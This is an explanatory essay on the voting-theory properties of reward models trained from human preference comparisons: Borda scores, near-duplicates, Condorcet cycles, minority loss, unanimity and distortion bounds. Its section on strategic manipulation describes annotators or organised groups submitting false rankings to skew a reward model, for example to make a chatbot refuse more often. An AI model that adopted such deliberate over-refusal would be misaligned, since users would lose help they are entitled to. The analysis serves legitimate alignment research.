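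Borda also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. Suppose 95% of users rate an explanation of how vaccines work at 5, and the other 5% rate it at −100. Its average rating is −0.25, so a chatbot that maximised average ratings would choose an evasive reply that everyone rates at 0. A reward model trained on comparisons between the two replies would score the explanation higher by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Most people would probably want the low-income students to count for more than their numbers, but not the vaccine opponents. Preference comparisons can't separate the two cases, because both groups appear in the data only as a minority of choices, so someone has to decide which strong preferences deserve extra weight.

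### Near-duplicates

The Borda score depends on which other answers are in the pool. In the grant example, adding four candidates that mention the grant but explain it badly reverses the ranking of the original two answers, even though no one's opinion of those two has changed. High-income users still like the answer without the grant best, then the clear explanation, then the four bad ones. Low-income students put the clear explanation first, the bad ones next and the answer without the grant last. The clear explanation now scores 0.2 + 4 × 1.0 = 4.2, and the answer without the grant scores 0.8 + 4 × 0.8 = 4.0.

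In this case the extra candidates helped, because they revealed how far down the low-income students ranked the answer without the grant. But extra candidates can also change the scores arbitrarily. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, so the reward model puts A ahead by 0.41. Now add B′, a near-copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each version, so its win rates add up to 1.2. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B′, which adds up to 1.4. The fitted scores now put B about 0.3 ahead of A, so the reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A.

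This flip requires annotators to notice the flaw in B′ every time. If they couldn't tell the copies apart, B would get only 0.5 against B′, and its total of 0.9 would leave it behind A. Indistinguishable copies can still change the order of other answers. Suppose 55% prefer A to C, 60% prefer A to B, and 68% prefer C to B. A leads C by 1.15 to 1.13. With a second copy of B in the pool, C leads A by 1.81 to 1.75, because C's higher win rate against B counts twice.

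Near-duplicates are common in preference data because developers sample candidate answers from language models, which tend to repeat themselves. The number of versions of an answer that annotators see therefore depends more on what the model tends to generate than on anyone's preferences. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard training is sensitive to such copies, and they demonstrate this with the prompt "Describe Paris". They had GPT-4o-mini write the descriptions and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original comparisons gave descriptions about romance the highest average score, but when they added near-copies of some descriptions, those about art had the highest average instead.

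Their remedy is to weight each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other candidate. In a square with answers at three of its corners, one corner answer has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy of that answer raises the combined weight only to 0.42. The training loss multiplies each comparison by the weights of both answers, and the reward model ranks answers by a weighted average of their wins. In the Paris experiment, the scores for the three topics hardly changed when the copies were added.

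In the example with A, B and C, weights of 1/3 for A, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for each copy of B return A to first place. But the guarantee assumes that annotators split nearly evenly between nearly identical answers, so it doesn't cover the case in which everyone notices the flaw in B′. In that case, with weights of 1/2 for A and 1/4 for each version of B, and counting each answer's match against itself as a draw, B still scores higher than A, 0.575 to 0.55.

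The remedy also needs a measure of similarity, and choosing one is partly a judgment about values. Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text. If an embedding places a religious and a secular reply to a grieving user close together because both are about grief, the weighting would treat them as two copies of one answer, although the difference matters more than anything else to some users. Halpern and colleagues write that the developer no longer has to detect duplicates but must specify when answers count as close. How much harm near-duplicates do in practice is also unclear. Procaccia and colleagues say that their case study can't show how common the problem is, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris would probably not divide so sharply by topic.

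### Reasons to misreport

Under Borda, annotators can sometimes gain by falsely ranking their favourite's closest rival below an option that has no chance of winning. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6. Suppose two of the three people who like blue best answer honestly about blue but choose green over red, although they prefer red. Red's total then falls from 7 to 5, green's rises from 2 to 4, and blue wins with 6.

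Anyone who understands the rule can manipulate a reward model in the same way. An annotator who wants a chatbot to refuse more often could mark careful, helpful answers as worse than useless ones, to lower the scores of the answers that compete with refusals. Switching to another voting rule generally wouldn't remove the problem. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule that picks a single winner and allows three or more possible winners can be manipulated, unless it always follows one person's wishes.

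Strategic manipulation is probably a minor worry with hired annotators. Each supplies a tiny part of the data, sees only the pairs the developer chooses, and may not care what the model says. The risk is greater when developers train on feedback from the public, since an organised group could submit thousands of judgments. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists strategic manipulation among the unsolved problems of systems that learn from many people's preferences.

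*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a partial defence that judges a policy by a cautious estimate of its median value across annotators. A median is hard to manipulate, because someone who is already below it can't lower it by exaggerating her dislike. The most an annotator can gain by lying shrinks as the data grows. The paper also proves that methods that discourage lying produce policies that are less valuable to the annotators. A median would also ignore the low-income students, who are only 20% of the users.

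### Taking a majority vote first

Developers sometimes collect several judgments of the same pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. P(a ≻ b) is then 1 if most annotators prefer a and 0 if most prefer b. The proof above still holds with these values, so an answer's total is now the number of opponents it beats by majority. Ranking answers by this number is called Copeland's rule.

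In the example with five people and three colours, blue beats both red and green by three to two. Blue therefore has two wins, red has one and green has none, so blue now wins and its supporters no longer need to lie. In the example with a flawed copy, A beats both B and B′ and keeps first place. If one answer beats every other by majority, Copeland's rule always picks it, but Borda sometimes doesn't.

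Keeping only the majority label makes a 51% majority indistinguishable from a 99% majority. In the grant example, every label would favour leaving the grant out, and the training data would not show that 20% of users disagreed. The learned gap would widen from −1.39 to the limit set by the penalty on large scores. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects deliberately reduce their labels this way and treat the disagreement as noise.

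In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) recommend the majority vote and argue that it explains why RLHF works well even though Borda violates many requirements of voting theory. Most datasets have only one annotator per comparison, so every recorded share is already 0 or 1, and standard training coincides with Copeland's rule. They call this match largely incidental, because developers use one annotator to save money. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists this result alongside the Borda result, and the two can look contradictory.

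The two results are consistent if "majority" means the majority in the recorded data, which may differ from the majority in the population. With one annotator per pair, the recorded majority is whatever that person chose, so if 60% of the population prefers A, there is a 40% chance that the label is B. Standard training then follows that label. But a reward model doesn't usually learn each pair separately. If a thousand people ask about painkillers in slightly different words, and one annotator judges each conversation, a network that treats the conversations alike will learn from the overall split of 700 to 300. The result then depends again on the share of annotators who prefer each answer, as in a Borda count. The explanation by Xiao and colleagues therefore seems weaker than the theorem behind it, which is correct for a model that can fit every recorded choice.

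### Other losses, other voting rules

The voting rule follows from the loss, so developers could pick a different loss to get a different rule, but they can't get every rule from comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled comparisons are enough for Borda, Copeland, and maximin, which judges an answer by its worst result against any other answer. They are not enough for a rule that counts first choices. For example, if one voter ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair is tied and the first choices are B and C. If the rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A, every pair would still be tied, but the first choices would be A and C. Among rules that give points for each place in a person's ranking, Borda is the only one that comparison data can support.

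An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, designed losses for two rules other than Borda. One is Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest recorded choices. If d is the winner's score minus the loser's, their loss for one comparison is

loss = σ(−d / τ)

where τ is a small positive number. The loss is close to 0 when the scores agree with the choice and close to 1 when they don't, so adding it up over the dataset roughly counts the contradictions. The usual logistic loss keeps growing as the model gets a choice more badly wrong, which is why lopsided results such as 90 to 10 pull so hard on the scores. In the colour example, the order blue, red, green contradicts 4 of the 15 choices, and Borda's order of red, blue, green contradicts 5, so Kemeny's rule picks blue.

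Their other loss is meant to imitate Copeland's rule:

loss = −tanh(k(σ(d / τ) − ½)) + λd² / 2

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, levels off at −1 and 1, k sets how quickly it does so, and the last term keeps the scores finite. Their proofs show that this loss follows the majority on any single pair, but not that it ranks answers by the number of opponents they beat. When k is large and λ is small, each choice adds about −1 to the loss if the scores agree with it and about 1 if they don't. The total then counts contradictions, as the Kemeny loss does. When the majorities fit into one consistent order, Kemeny's and Copeland's rules give the same ranking. A developer who wants Copeland's rule can get it more directly by taking a majority vote and training with the usual loss.

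An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a separate free score for each option. When they mixed groups with different preferences, the logistic loss often failed to select the option that beat every other option by majority, while the Kemeny loss always selected it. These tests involved no language models, and the new losses may be harder to use at scale. The logistic loss has a single lowest point and corrects the model most strongly on the choices it gets most wrong. The Kemeny loss is nearly flat for those choices, so training barely corrects a reward model that starts out confidently wrong about a pair.

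## Can one score be faithful to a divided population?

Standard training ranks answers by their Borda scores, but a developer could choose another loss or voting rule. Several theorems suggest that no choice would be good enough. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. A score shared by everyone can serve a minority poorly, and the harm grows as the minority's preferences become more distinctive. A score built from fixed features can even rank one answer below another when every annotator prefers the first. These results rest on different assumptions and use different definitions of faithfulness.

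### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their choices are pooled.

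No score can follow these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one-third with the other, so all three have the same Borda score, and Bradley–Terry training gives them equal rewards. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, with an average loss of 0.693. A model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.637. A developer would probably not notice such a small difference.

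Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, define a reward model as capturing a population's preferences if it gives the higher score to whichever answer more than half the population prefers. They prove that, if every annotator has a strict ranking and no pair is exactly tied, such a model exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a model because the scores would have to fall at every step and still return to their starting value. If there is no cycle, the majority preferences put the answers in a single consistent order, and numbering them from the bottom up gives a suitable score. Liu and colleagues also show that every longer cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so checking triples is enough.

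Matching the actual percentages is harder. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds have to multiply, so if 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the odds of preferring A to C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or about 69%. Any other figure rules out an exact fit, even if the majorities are consistent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* states the general condition that, for every triple, the logarithms of the odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the cycle above, they add up to 3 × ln 2 = 2.08.

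Even when a score that follows the majorities exists, training may not find it. In the population from the last section where the reward model put B first, most people preferred A to B, A to C and B to C. There is no cycle, so a score with A on top would capture those preferences in Liu and colleagues' sense, but minimizing the standard loss produces a different score. Their definition also ignores minorities. Two answers can't form a cycle, so by their definition a score that ranks the reply without the Pell Grant first captures the college applicants' preferences, even though 20% of them badly need to hear about the grant.

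A reward model can also miss a cycle because its features don't distinguish the answers. If A and C have identical features, the model has to give them the same score, which hides the contradiction. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* splits the avoidable loss into a part due to answers the features don't distinguish and a part due to contradictions between the preferences that remain visible. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, and the paper concludes that a richer representation can be worse. In the example with three equal groups, though, the total is 0.057 per comparison whether the features make A and C identical or distinguish all three answers and the model rates them equally. More generally, richer features can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the score doesn't have to depend on them. If they make a real reward model worse, there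 must be another cause, such as too little data.

### Are cycles nearly certain?

Liu and colleagues go on to argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They consider a panel of at least three annotators who each rank the same n answers to a prompt. If every ranking is equally likely, then

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as answers are added. They prove a similar result for the Luce model, which allows some answers to be more popular than others. Each answer i has a weight λᵢ, and an annotator fills in her ranking from the top, each time picking one of the remaining answers with a probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the size of the panel. From this, Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward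 model will very probably fail to capture human preferences.

The conclusion holds for the panel but not for the population it comes from. Under the Luce model, the probability that a random annotator prefers answer i to answer j is

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ) = σ(ln λᵢ − ln λⱼ)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with ln λᵢ as the score, so one score describes the whole population perfectly. The cycles come from asking only a few people. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, for example, 60% of the population prefer the first answer to the second, 67% prefer the second to the third, and 75% prefer the first to the third. These majorities form no cycle, but three annotators drawn at random will produce one about 3% of the time. A hundred answers contain 161,700 triples, so a small panel is almost bound to produce a cycle somewhere. If the weights all differ, a large enough panel will eliminate the cycles. If all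 rankings are equally likely, every pair is tied in the population, so there are no majorities for a score to represent.

The theorem is still a useful warning to developers who take majority votes among a few annotators, since some of the resulting labels will probably contradict one another. But annotators usually see at most four answers to a prompt, and a single cycle among thousands of triples would barely affect a reward model.

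Liu and colleagues simulated preferences over three answers by drawing the shares of the six possible rankings at random, and about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. The rate could differ for real people, who might agree much more than the random draws or split along lines that make cycles more common. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2001 study that found cycles in real data, but they give no rate for judgments of chatbot answers.

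*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a much higher figure, but it treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length, rather than people, as the voters that rank language models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. The search covered every set of three measures out of six, so each subject had many chances to show a cycle. Measures like speed and accuracy also conflict in ways that annotators may not. Still, the result suggests that one person's preferences can form a cycle. Someone who judges answers by helpfulness, caution and brevity, and picks whichever wins on two of the three, could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

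How much harm a cycle does depends on the policy. If the scores are equal, training doesn't change the policy, so a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability still gives each group its favourite a third of the time, which seems fair. If instead 40% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and the other two groups make up 30% each, the scores become about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C, which is still close to a tie. But with β = 0.1, the trained policy gives A 75% of the time, B 20% and C 5%, even though 60% of annotators prefer C to A.

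### What a minority loses

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives a minimum loss for a group whose preferences differ from everyone else's. It measures the diversity of two groups by the total variation distance between their preferences. For a single pair of answers, this is the difference between the shares of each group that prefer the first answer. In the painkiller example, if 90% of one group and 20% of another want the number of tablets, the distance is 0.7.

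Suppose the first group makes up 80% of annotators. The pooled share who want the number is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 20% = 76%, which is 14 points below the majority's 90% and 56 points above the minority's 20%. With two groups, the distance between a group and the pooled data is (1 − η) times the distance between the groups, where η is that group's share of the data. The smaller group is therefore further from the preferences that the reward model learns.

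Chakraborty and colleagues carry this difference through to the policy. For a group with share η, they state that

alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64 β² L)] · [ε(1 − η) / D²]

The alignment gap is how much lower the shared policy scores than a policy trained only for the group, when both are judged by the penalised objective with the group's own reward model. The number ε measures how distinctive the group is. It is the group's distance from some other group minus the largest distance between that other group and any of the rest, and it must be positive. With only two groups, it is the distance between them. D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors that represent answers, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, which is close to zero if some combination of features barely varies in the data. As before, β sets the strength of the penalty. L is a constant from the step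 of the proof that converts a difference between scores into a difference between policies.

The proof assumes that each group's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a score that is a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that one such score fits the pooled preferences exactly. Pooling groups with different preferences usually violates this second assumption, because the model requires the odds of preferring A to C to equal the odds of preferring A to B times the odds of preferring B to C, and pooled odds usually don't satisfy this.

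The formula makes sense in predicting that small and distinctive groups lose more, but it is less convincing as a way to calculate how much they lose. As β approaches zero, the right side grows without limit unless L grows too, even though the gap can't become much larger than the range of the group's scores. The published proof sketch also bounds the gap by the square of the difference between scores. That seems to lead to ε²(1 − η)² instead of ε(1 − η), which gives a weaker bound whenever ε(1 − η) is below one half.

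### One score or one policy?

The alignment gap compares a shared policy with one tailored to each group, so part of the gap comes from sharing any policy at all. Suppose two groups want opposite answers, and each values its preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. If the shared policy gives the first group's preferred answer with probability q, and we ignore the penalty, that group loses 1 − q compared with having its own policy, and the other group loses q. These losses add up to 1 for any q, so the total is the same whether the developer chose q using one score, using two scores or at random.

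After standard training with a weak penalty, q is close to 1 if the first group is larger, so the smaller group bears nearly all of the loss. A different single score could divide the loss differently. The equation behind direct preference optimization, which expresses the score in terms of the policy, holds for any policy that gives positive probability to the same answers as the reference policy. Every such policy is therefore optimal for some single score. If one of these policies is a fair compromise, a single score could produce it, but training on pooled comparisons may find a different score.

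Chakraborty and colleagues illustrated this by using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80% of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, hardly caring about length. A minority supplied the other 20% and preferred shorter reviews, hardly caring about sentiment. After standard training with one reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The researchers then trained a policy with a separate reward model for each group, always improving the result for whichever group was worse off. Its reviews were both positive and short.

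The two groups' wishes were compatible, so one shared policy could satisfy both, and one score could have done so too. Suppose annotators choose at random when two reviews differ only in a way they don't care about. When two reviews are equally positive, half of the majority and all of the minority choose the shorter one, or 60% of annotators overall. When two reviews are equally short, 90% choose the more positive one. A short, positive review then has the highest Borda score, and an ideally trained reward model would rank it first. The experiment probably failed because the data rewarded brevity too weakly or because positive reviews tended to be longer.

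A second experiment varied the relative size of the groups. GPT-4 played annotators with two different sets of preferences, and the researchers measured how often one reward model predicted each group's choices. With equal groups, it was right 67% of the time for the first and 70% for the second. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 73% and 49%, and at ten to one they were 72% and 42%. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the reward model had become worse than chance for the minority. It was about equally accurate for both groups when they supplied equal amounts of data, so much of the minority's loss in accuracy came from the mix of annotators.

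### An answer that everyone prefers can score lower

Unanimity, also known as Pareto optimality, is a much weaker requirement. If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer must get the higher score. A reward model that can set each answer's score independently always meets this requirement. If everyone prefers E to D, anyone who prefers D to a third answer also prefers E to that answer. E therefore wins at least as often as D against other answers, and it wins every comparison with D.

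In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that this guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. A reward model has this form if developers freeze the language model and train only the final layer.

Four answers are enough to show the problem. Suppose each is rated from 0 to 100 for helpfulness and for caution. Every annotator compares every pair, but 80% judge only by helpfulness and the other 20% judge only by caution.

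| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| E | 21 | 83 | −0.04 |
| F | 70 | 60 | 1.18 |
| G | 75 | 40 | 1.65 |

Everyone prefers E to D, since E is both more helpful and more cautious. On every other pair, annotators split 80 to 20. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives weights of about 0.016 per point of helpfulness and −0.020 per point of caution. E gains 0.016 for its extra point of helpfulness and loses 0.059 for its three extra points of caution, so it scores below D.

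The negative weight on caution is surprising, because no annotator dislikes caution. It comes mostly from the comparison between F and G. G is only 5 points more helpful than F, but 80% of annotators prefer it. If helpfulness alone explained that majority, each point would have to be worth about 0.28. F would then have a reward 14 higher than D, and the reward model would predict an almost unanimous preference for F when the real split is 80 to 20. Penalising caution separates F from G with less error, because their caution ratings differ by 20 points. The unanimous preference for E over D favours a positive weight on caution, but D and E have such similar ratings that it has little effect.

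Any positive weights on both features would rank E above D. Minimizing the loss instead produces weights that get this unanimous pair wrong, because they fit the percentages for other pairs better.

Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a broad family of convex losses, including the logistic loss. They also prove that taking a majority vote first doesn't solve the problem, because no method that produces a weighted sum and uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee that it will respect unanimous preferences. They do offer a method that works when each annotator's ranking fits some weighting of the features. It considers only rankings that a weighted sum can produce and that respect every unanimous preference, and fills the places from the top with the answers that win the most majority votes.

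Making the reward model more flexible does not guarantee unanimity. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their example for degree d uses d(d + 1) + 2 answers, which is 4 for a weighted sum (degree 1) and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, and conjecture that it extends to transformers, the networks behind language models. Both proofs fix the type of reward model first, then construct enough answers to exceed its flexibility. Models of these types therefore can't guarantee unanimity on every dataset, but failures could be rare. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features together with the final layer, so the fixed-feature theorem describes a special case.

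Better data can restore unanimity for weighted sums. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity holds if comparisons point equally often in every direction of the feature space, the two answers in each pair are always the same distance apart, and at least two annotators weight the features differently. The four answers above are far from this ideal, because five of the six comparisons trade caution for helpfulness and the other is the shortest. Developers can correct for distance by rescaling each comparison, but covering more directions may require new data. Even then, the score can go against some majorities.

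Hundreds of annotators rarely all agree, but Hollender and Kraiczy apply the unanimity requirement to written principles instead of people. If the "voters" are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, violating the requirement means that an answer can be better on all three and still score lower.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured such failures in real rankings from the Habermas Machine, a project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic under discussion. Taking 500 groups at a time, they turned each statement into 768 fixed features and fitted a weighted sum of these features with the Bradley–Terry loss. The resulting score reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. A method that directly penalises reversals reduced these rates to 0.4% and 1.7%.

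The features therefore allowed a much more faithful weighting than the one obtained with the usual loss. However, these percentages describe the rankings used for fitting, and 768 weights can easily fit 2,000 statements closely, so they don't show which method would do better on new statements. Nasipuri and colleagues also note an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' published proof, but say that the theorem still holds after correcting it.

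### A score that is told who is asking

All of these results concern a score that depends only on the prompt and the answer. Casper and colleagues' claim that a single reward function can't represent a diverse society needs the same restriction, because a single function could also take the person as an input and score the same answer differently for different people.

It isn't enough to add the person's group as one more feature in a weighted sum. If the score is

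r(x, y, u) = w_h × helpfulness + w_c × caution + a_u

where u is the group, then a_u is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels out, and the model learns the same weights as before. The weights themselves have to depend on the group:

r(x, y, u) = w_h(u) × helpfulness + w_c(u) × caution

In the example with four answers, giving one group a positive weight on helpfulness alone and the other a positive weight on caution alone would reproduce every choice. Each of the three groups in the Condorcet cycle would get a score that matches its own ranking. A policy that also receives the group as an input could give each group its preferred answers, and the alignment gap would disappear.

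This works only if the developer knows which differences matter, and for everyday prompts nationality, age and gender seem poor guides. It also requires different people to receive different answers. When a model writes one notice for a whole town, knowing what each reader would prefer doesn't determine what the notice should contain. The developer could choose at random. A maximal lottery, for instance, draws from a mix of answers that no other mix beats in expected pairwise votes. But the whole town would still get whichever notice was drawn.

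## Does a single score at least serve people well on average?

A score that can't reproduce everyone's preferences might still favour answers with a high average utility. The student-aid example showed that comparisons can fail to identify these answers when people always choose the answer they prefer. This can also happen when people choose less consistently if they care less, however many choices developers collect.

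### One even split, several populations

Suppose annotators choose between two answers and half of them pick the first. They may all be indifferent. Or a quarter of them may strongly prefer the first answer, with a score gap of 2.94, while the rest mildly prefer the second, with a gap of 0.62. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group then picks the first answer 95% of the time and the second group picks it 35% of the time. The overall share is

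0.25 × 95% + 0.75 × 35% = 50%

but the mean gap is 0.25 × 2.94 − 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.27 in favour of the first answer. If both groups' preferences were reversed, the split would still be even and the second answer would be better by 0.27. A reward model gives the two answers equal scores in all three populations.

These annotators, unlike people who always make the same choice, reveal how strongly they feel, but only over many repetitions. If one person chooses the first answer 95% of the time, we can calculate that her gap is 2.94. Pooling people loses this information because the logistic curve flattens at the ends. Widening one person's gap from 0 to 1 raises her chance of choosing the better answer by 23 percentage points, but widening it from 3 to 4 adds only 3. Halpern and colleagues note that the average would be recoverable only if probabilities rose linearly with the gap.

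### The smallest loss that any method can guarantee

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility this can cost. They give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume that she prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))

For the rest of this section, β measures how sharply choices respond to utility, not the strength of the penalty in policy training. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. If she values them at 0.6 and 0.5, she picks the better one 62% of the time.

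The distortion of a method is the worst case, over all populations, of the ratio

best achievable average utility / average utility that the method delivers

when the method has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that in some population a better policy would give people three times as much on average.

If each person supplies only one comparison and there are many candidate answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

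(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. This number is the ratio of two slopes. For two answers of nearly equal value, the chance of choosing the better one rises by 1.25 per unit of utility. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it rises by only 0.493 per unit. Mild preferences can therefore count up to 1.25/0.493 = 2.53 times as much as strong ones, relative to what is at stake.

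The proof constructs a population in which this does the most damage. Suppose one of 100 answers is special. About 2.5% of people value it at 1 and the other answers at 0, while everyone else values it at 0 and each of the other answers at 0.01. Every comparison then splits evenly, so no method can do better than guess which answer is special. The special answer's average utility is 0.025, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others.

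Those utilities are tiny, but much larger ones can produce a ratio that is only slightly lower. If 42% of people value the special answer at 1 and the other 58% value each of its rivals at 0.35, every comparison still splits evenly, and the average utility is 0.42 for the special answer and 0.20 for each rival. The ratio depends on where the utility scale starts, since adding the same small amount to every utility would bring the ratio closer to 1 without changing anyone's choices.

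### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A maximal lottery reaches this lower bound. The earlier Condorcet cycle shows how it works. In that cycle, 40% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 30% rank them C, A, B. A beats B and B beats C by 70 to 30, a margin of 0.4 each, while C beats A by 60 to 40, a margin of 0.2.

Any policy that always gives the same answer loses to another answer by majority. Giving each answer a third of the time doesn't work either. An opponent that always gives A gains 0.4 whenever it meets B and loses 0.2 whenever it meets C, so it comes out ahead by 0.07 on average. The mix needs more of C, which beats A, and less of B. If p_A, p_B and p_C are the probabilities of the three answers, no opponent can gain when

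- 0.2 p_C = 0.4 p_B, so that always giving A gains nothing
- 0.4 p_A = 0.4 p_C, so that always giving B gains nothing
- 0.4 p_B = 0.2 p_A, so that always giving C gains nothing

The solution is 40% A, 20% B and 40% C. These probabilities don't match the shares of people who like each answer best, since 30% like B best. And if one answer beats each of the others in a majority vote, the lottery always gives that answer. In the painkiller example, where 70% choose the number of tablets, the other 30% would never get the referral.

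Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to language models. Developers first train a preference model, which takes two answers to a prompt and predicts the probability that an annotator prefers the first. The model can represent a cycle because it doesn't have to score each answer separately. Two policies then answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the predicted probability that annotators prefer its answer. The policy trains against opponents built from its earlier versions, with the aim of reaching a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing alone. In practice, each side is also penalized for moving away from the reference policy. Without that penalty, the equilibrium for one prompt with a fixed list of answers is the maximal lottery.

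The proof of its distortion takes only a few lines. At equilibrium, the policy wins at least half of its contests against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. At β = 5, the two slopes then imply that

1.25 × (average utility of the Nash policy) ≥ 0.493 × (average utility of the best policy)

so the best policy can be at most 2.53 times as good. With the penalty, the same limit holds against every policy that drifts no further from the reference policy.

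One drawback of Nash learning is that two users who ask the same question may get different answers by chance, which is harmless for a poem but hard to defend for a medical dose. It also ignores how strongly people feel, except where that affects the shares. In the population with 100 answers, every mix ties with every other, so the method gives no basis for favouring the special one. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of an answer can affect a maximal lottery, however close they are, although exact copies don't.

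### What reward-based training can lose

Training with a reward model has weaker guarantees. These are the bounds that Gölz and colleagues prove, with numbers for β = 5:

| Method | Distortion without the penalty | Distortion with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least 2.5 | At least 2.5 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Reward model followed by policy training | Between 3.5 and 6.4 | Grows at least exponentially with β |
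| Direct preference optimization | Between 3.5 and 6.4 | Grows at least exponentially with β |

Without the penalty, reward-based training always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. The upper limit of 6.4 is the product of two factors of 2.53, one from comparing the Borda winner with an average candidate and the other from comparing the average candidate with the best answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same bounds because it uses the same loss.

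The penalty can make matters much worse. Suppose β is 5 and there are three kinds of answer, X, Y and Z. 3% of people value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. The other 97% value Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0. Y then wins 3.6% of its comparisons with Z, while X wins only 3.2%. If the candidates include 200 versions of Z for every one of X and one of Y, the comparisons with Z dominate the Borda scores, and the reward model ranks Y above X. Yet X wins 71% of its comparisons with Y, and the average utilities are 0.19 for X and 0.03 for Y.

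This mistake would be harmless if the policy could give Z, which has the highest average. But suppose the reference policy almost never writes Z and writes X and Y equally often. A limit on drift from the reference policy can then allow a complete switch to X or to Y, but not allow Z to become common. Training moves the policy to Y, and people get less than a sixth of the utility X would have given them. Nash learning avoids this because it uses the result for each pair, however rarely that pair appears in the data.

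Examples of this kind become exponentially worse as β grows. Distortion can be unlimited at any β if the two answers in a comparison aren't drawn independently, for example when a developer prefers to pair certain kinds of answer.

The example depends on a large mismatch between the candidates that annotators compared and the answers that the reference policy gives. Developers often sample candidates from the model they are about to train, which reduces the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad distortion can be when the candidates and the policy's answers match exactly. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, re-examines the exponential result for training that clips rewards to prevent extreme scores. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner", and its analysis centres on the same mismatch. Haghtalab worked on both papers, so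 the exponential bound is probably best read as a warning about reusing comparisons collected for a different model.

### From the worst case to ordinary data

A distortion of 2.5 means that users would lose 60% of what they could have had in the least favourable possible population. It isn't a forecast, because it doesn't measure how common such populations are. Under the conditions described earlier, Borda even ranks answers correctly by their averages.

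The bounds also assume that people with mild preferences choose inconsistently. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and β = 5, the student-aid example would produce an almost exactly even split instead of 80 to 20, because the majority cares so little. Even the unavoidable bound rises without limit as β grows and choices become more predictable. No one has established the right β for judgments of chatbot answers. Gölz and colleagues suggest that people might choose the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons, which gives a β of 4.6 and an unavoidable distortion of 2.34.

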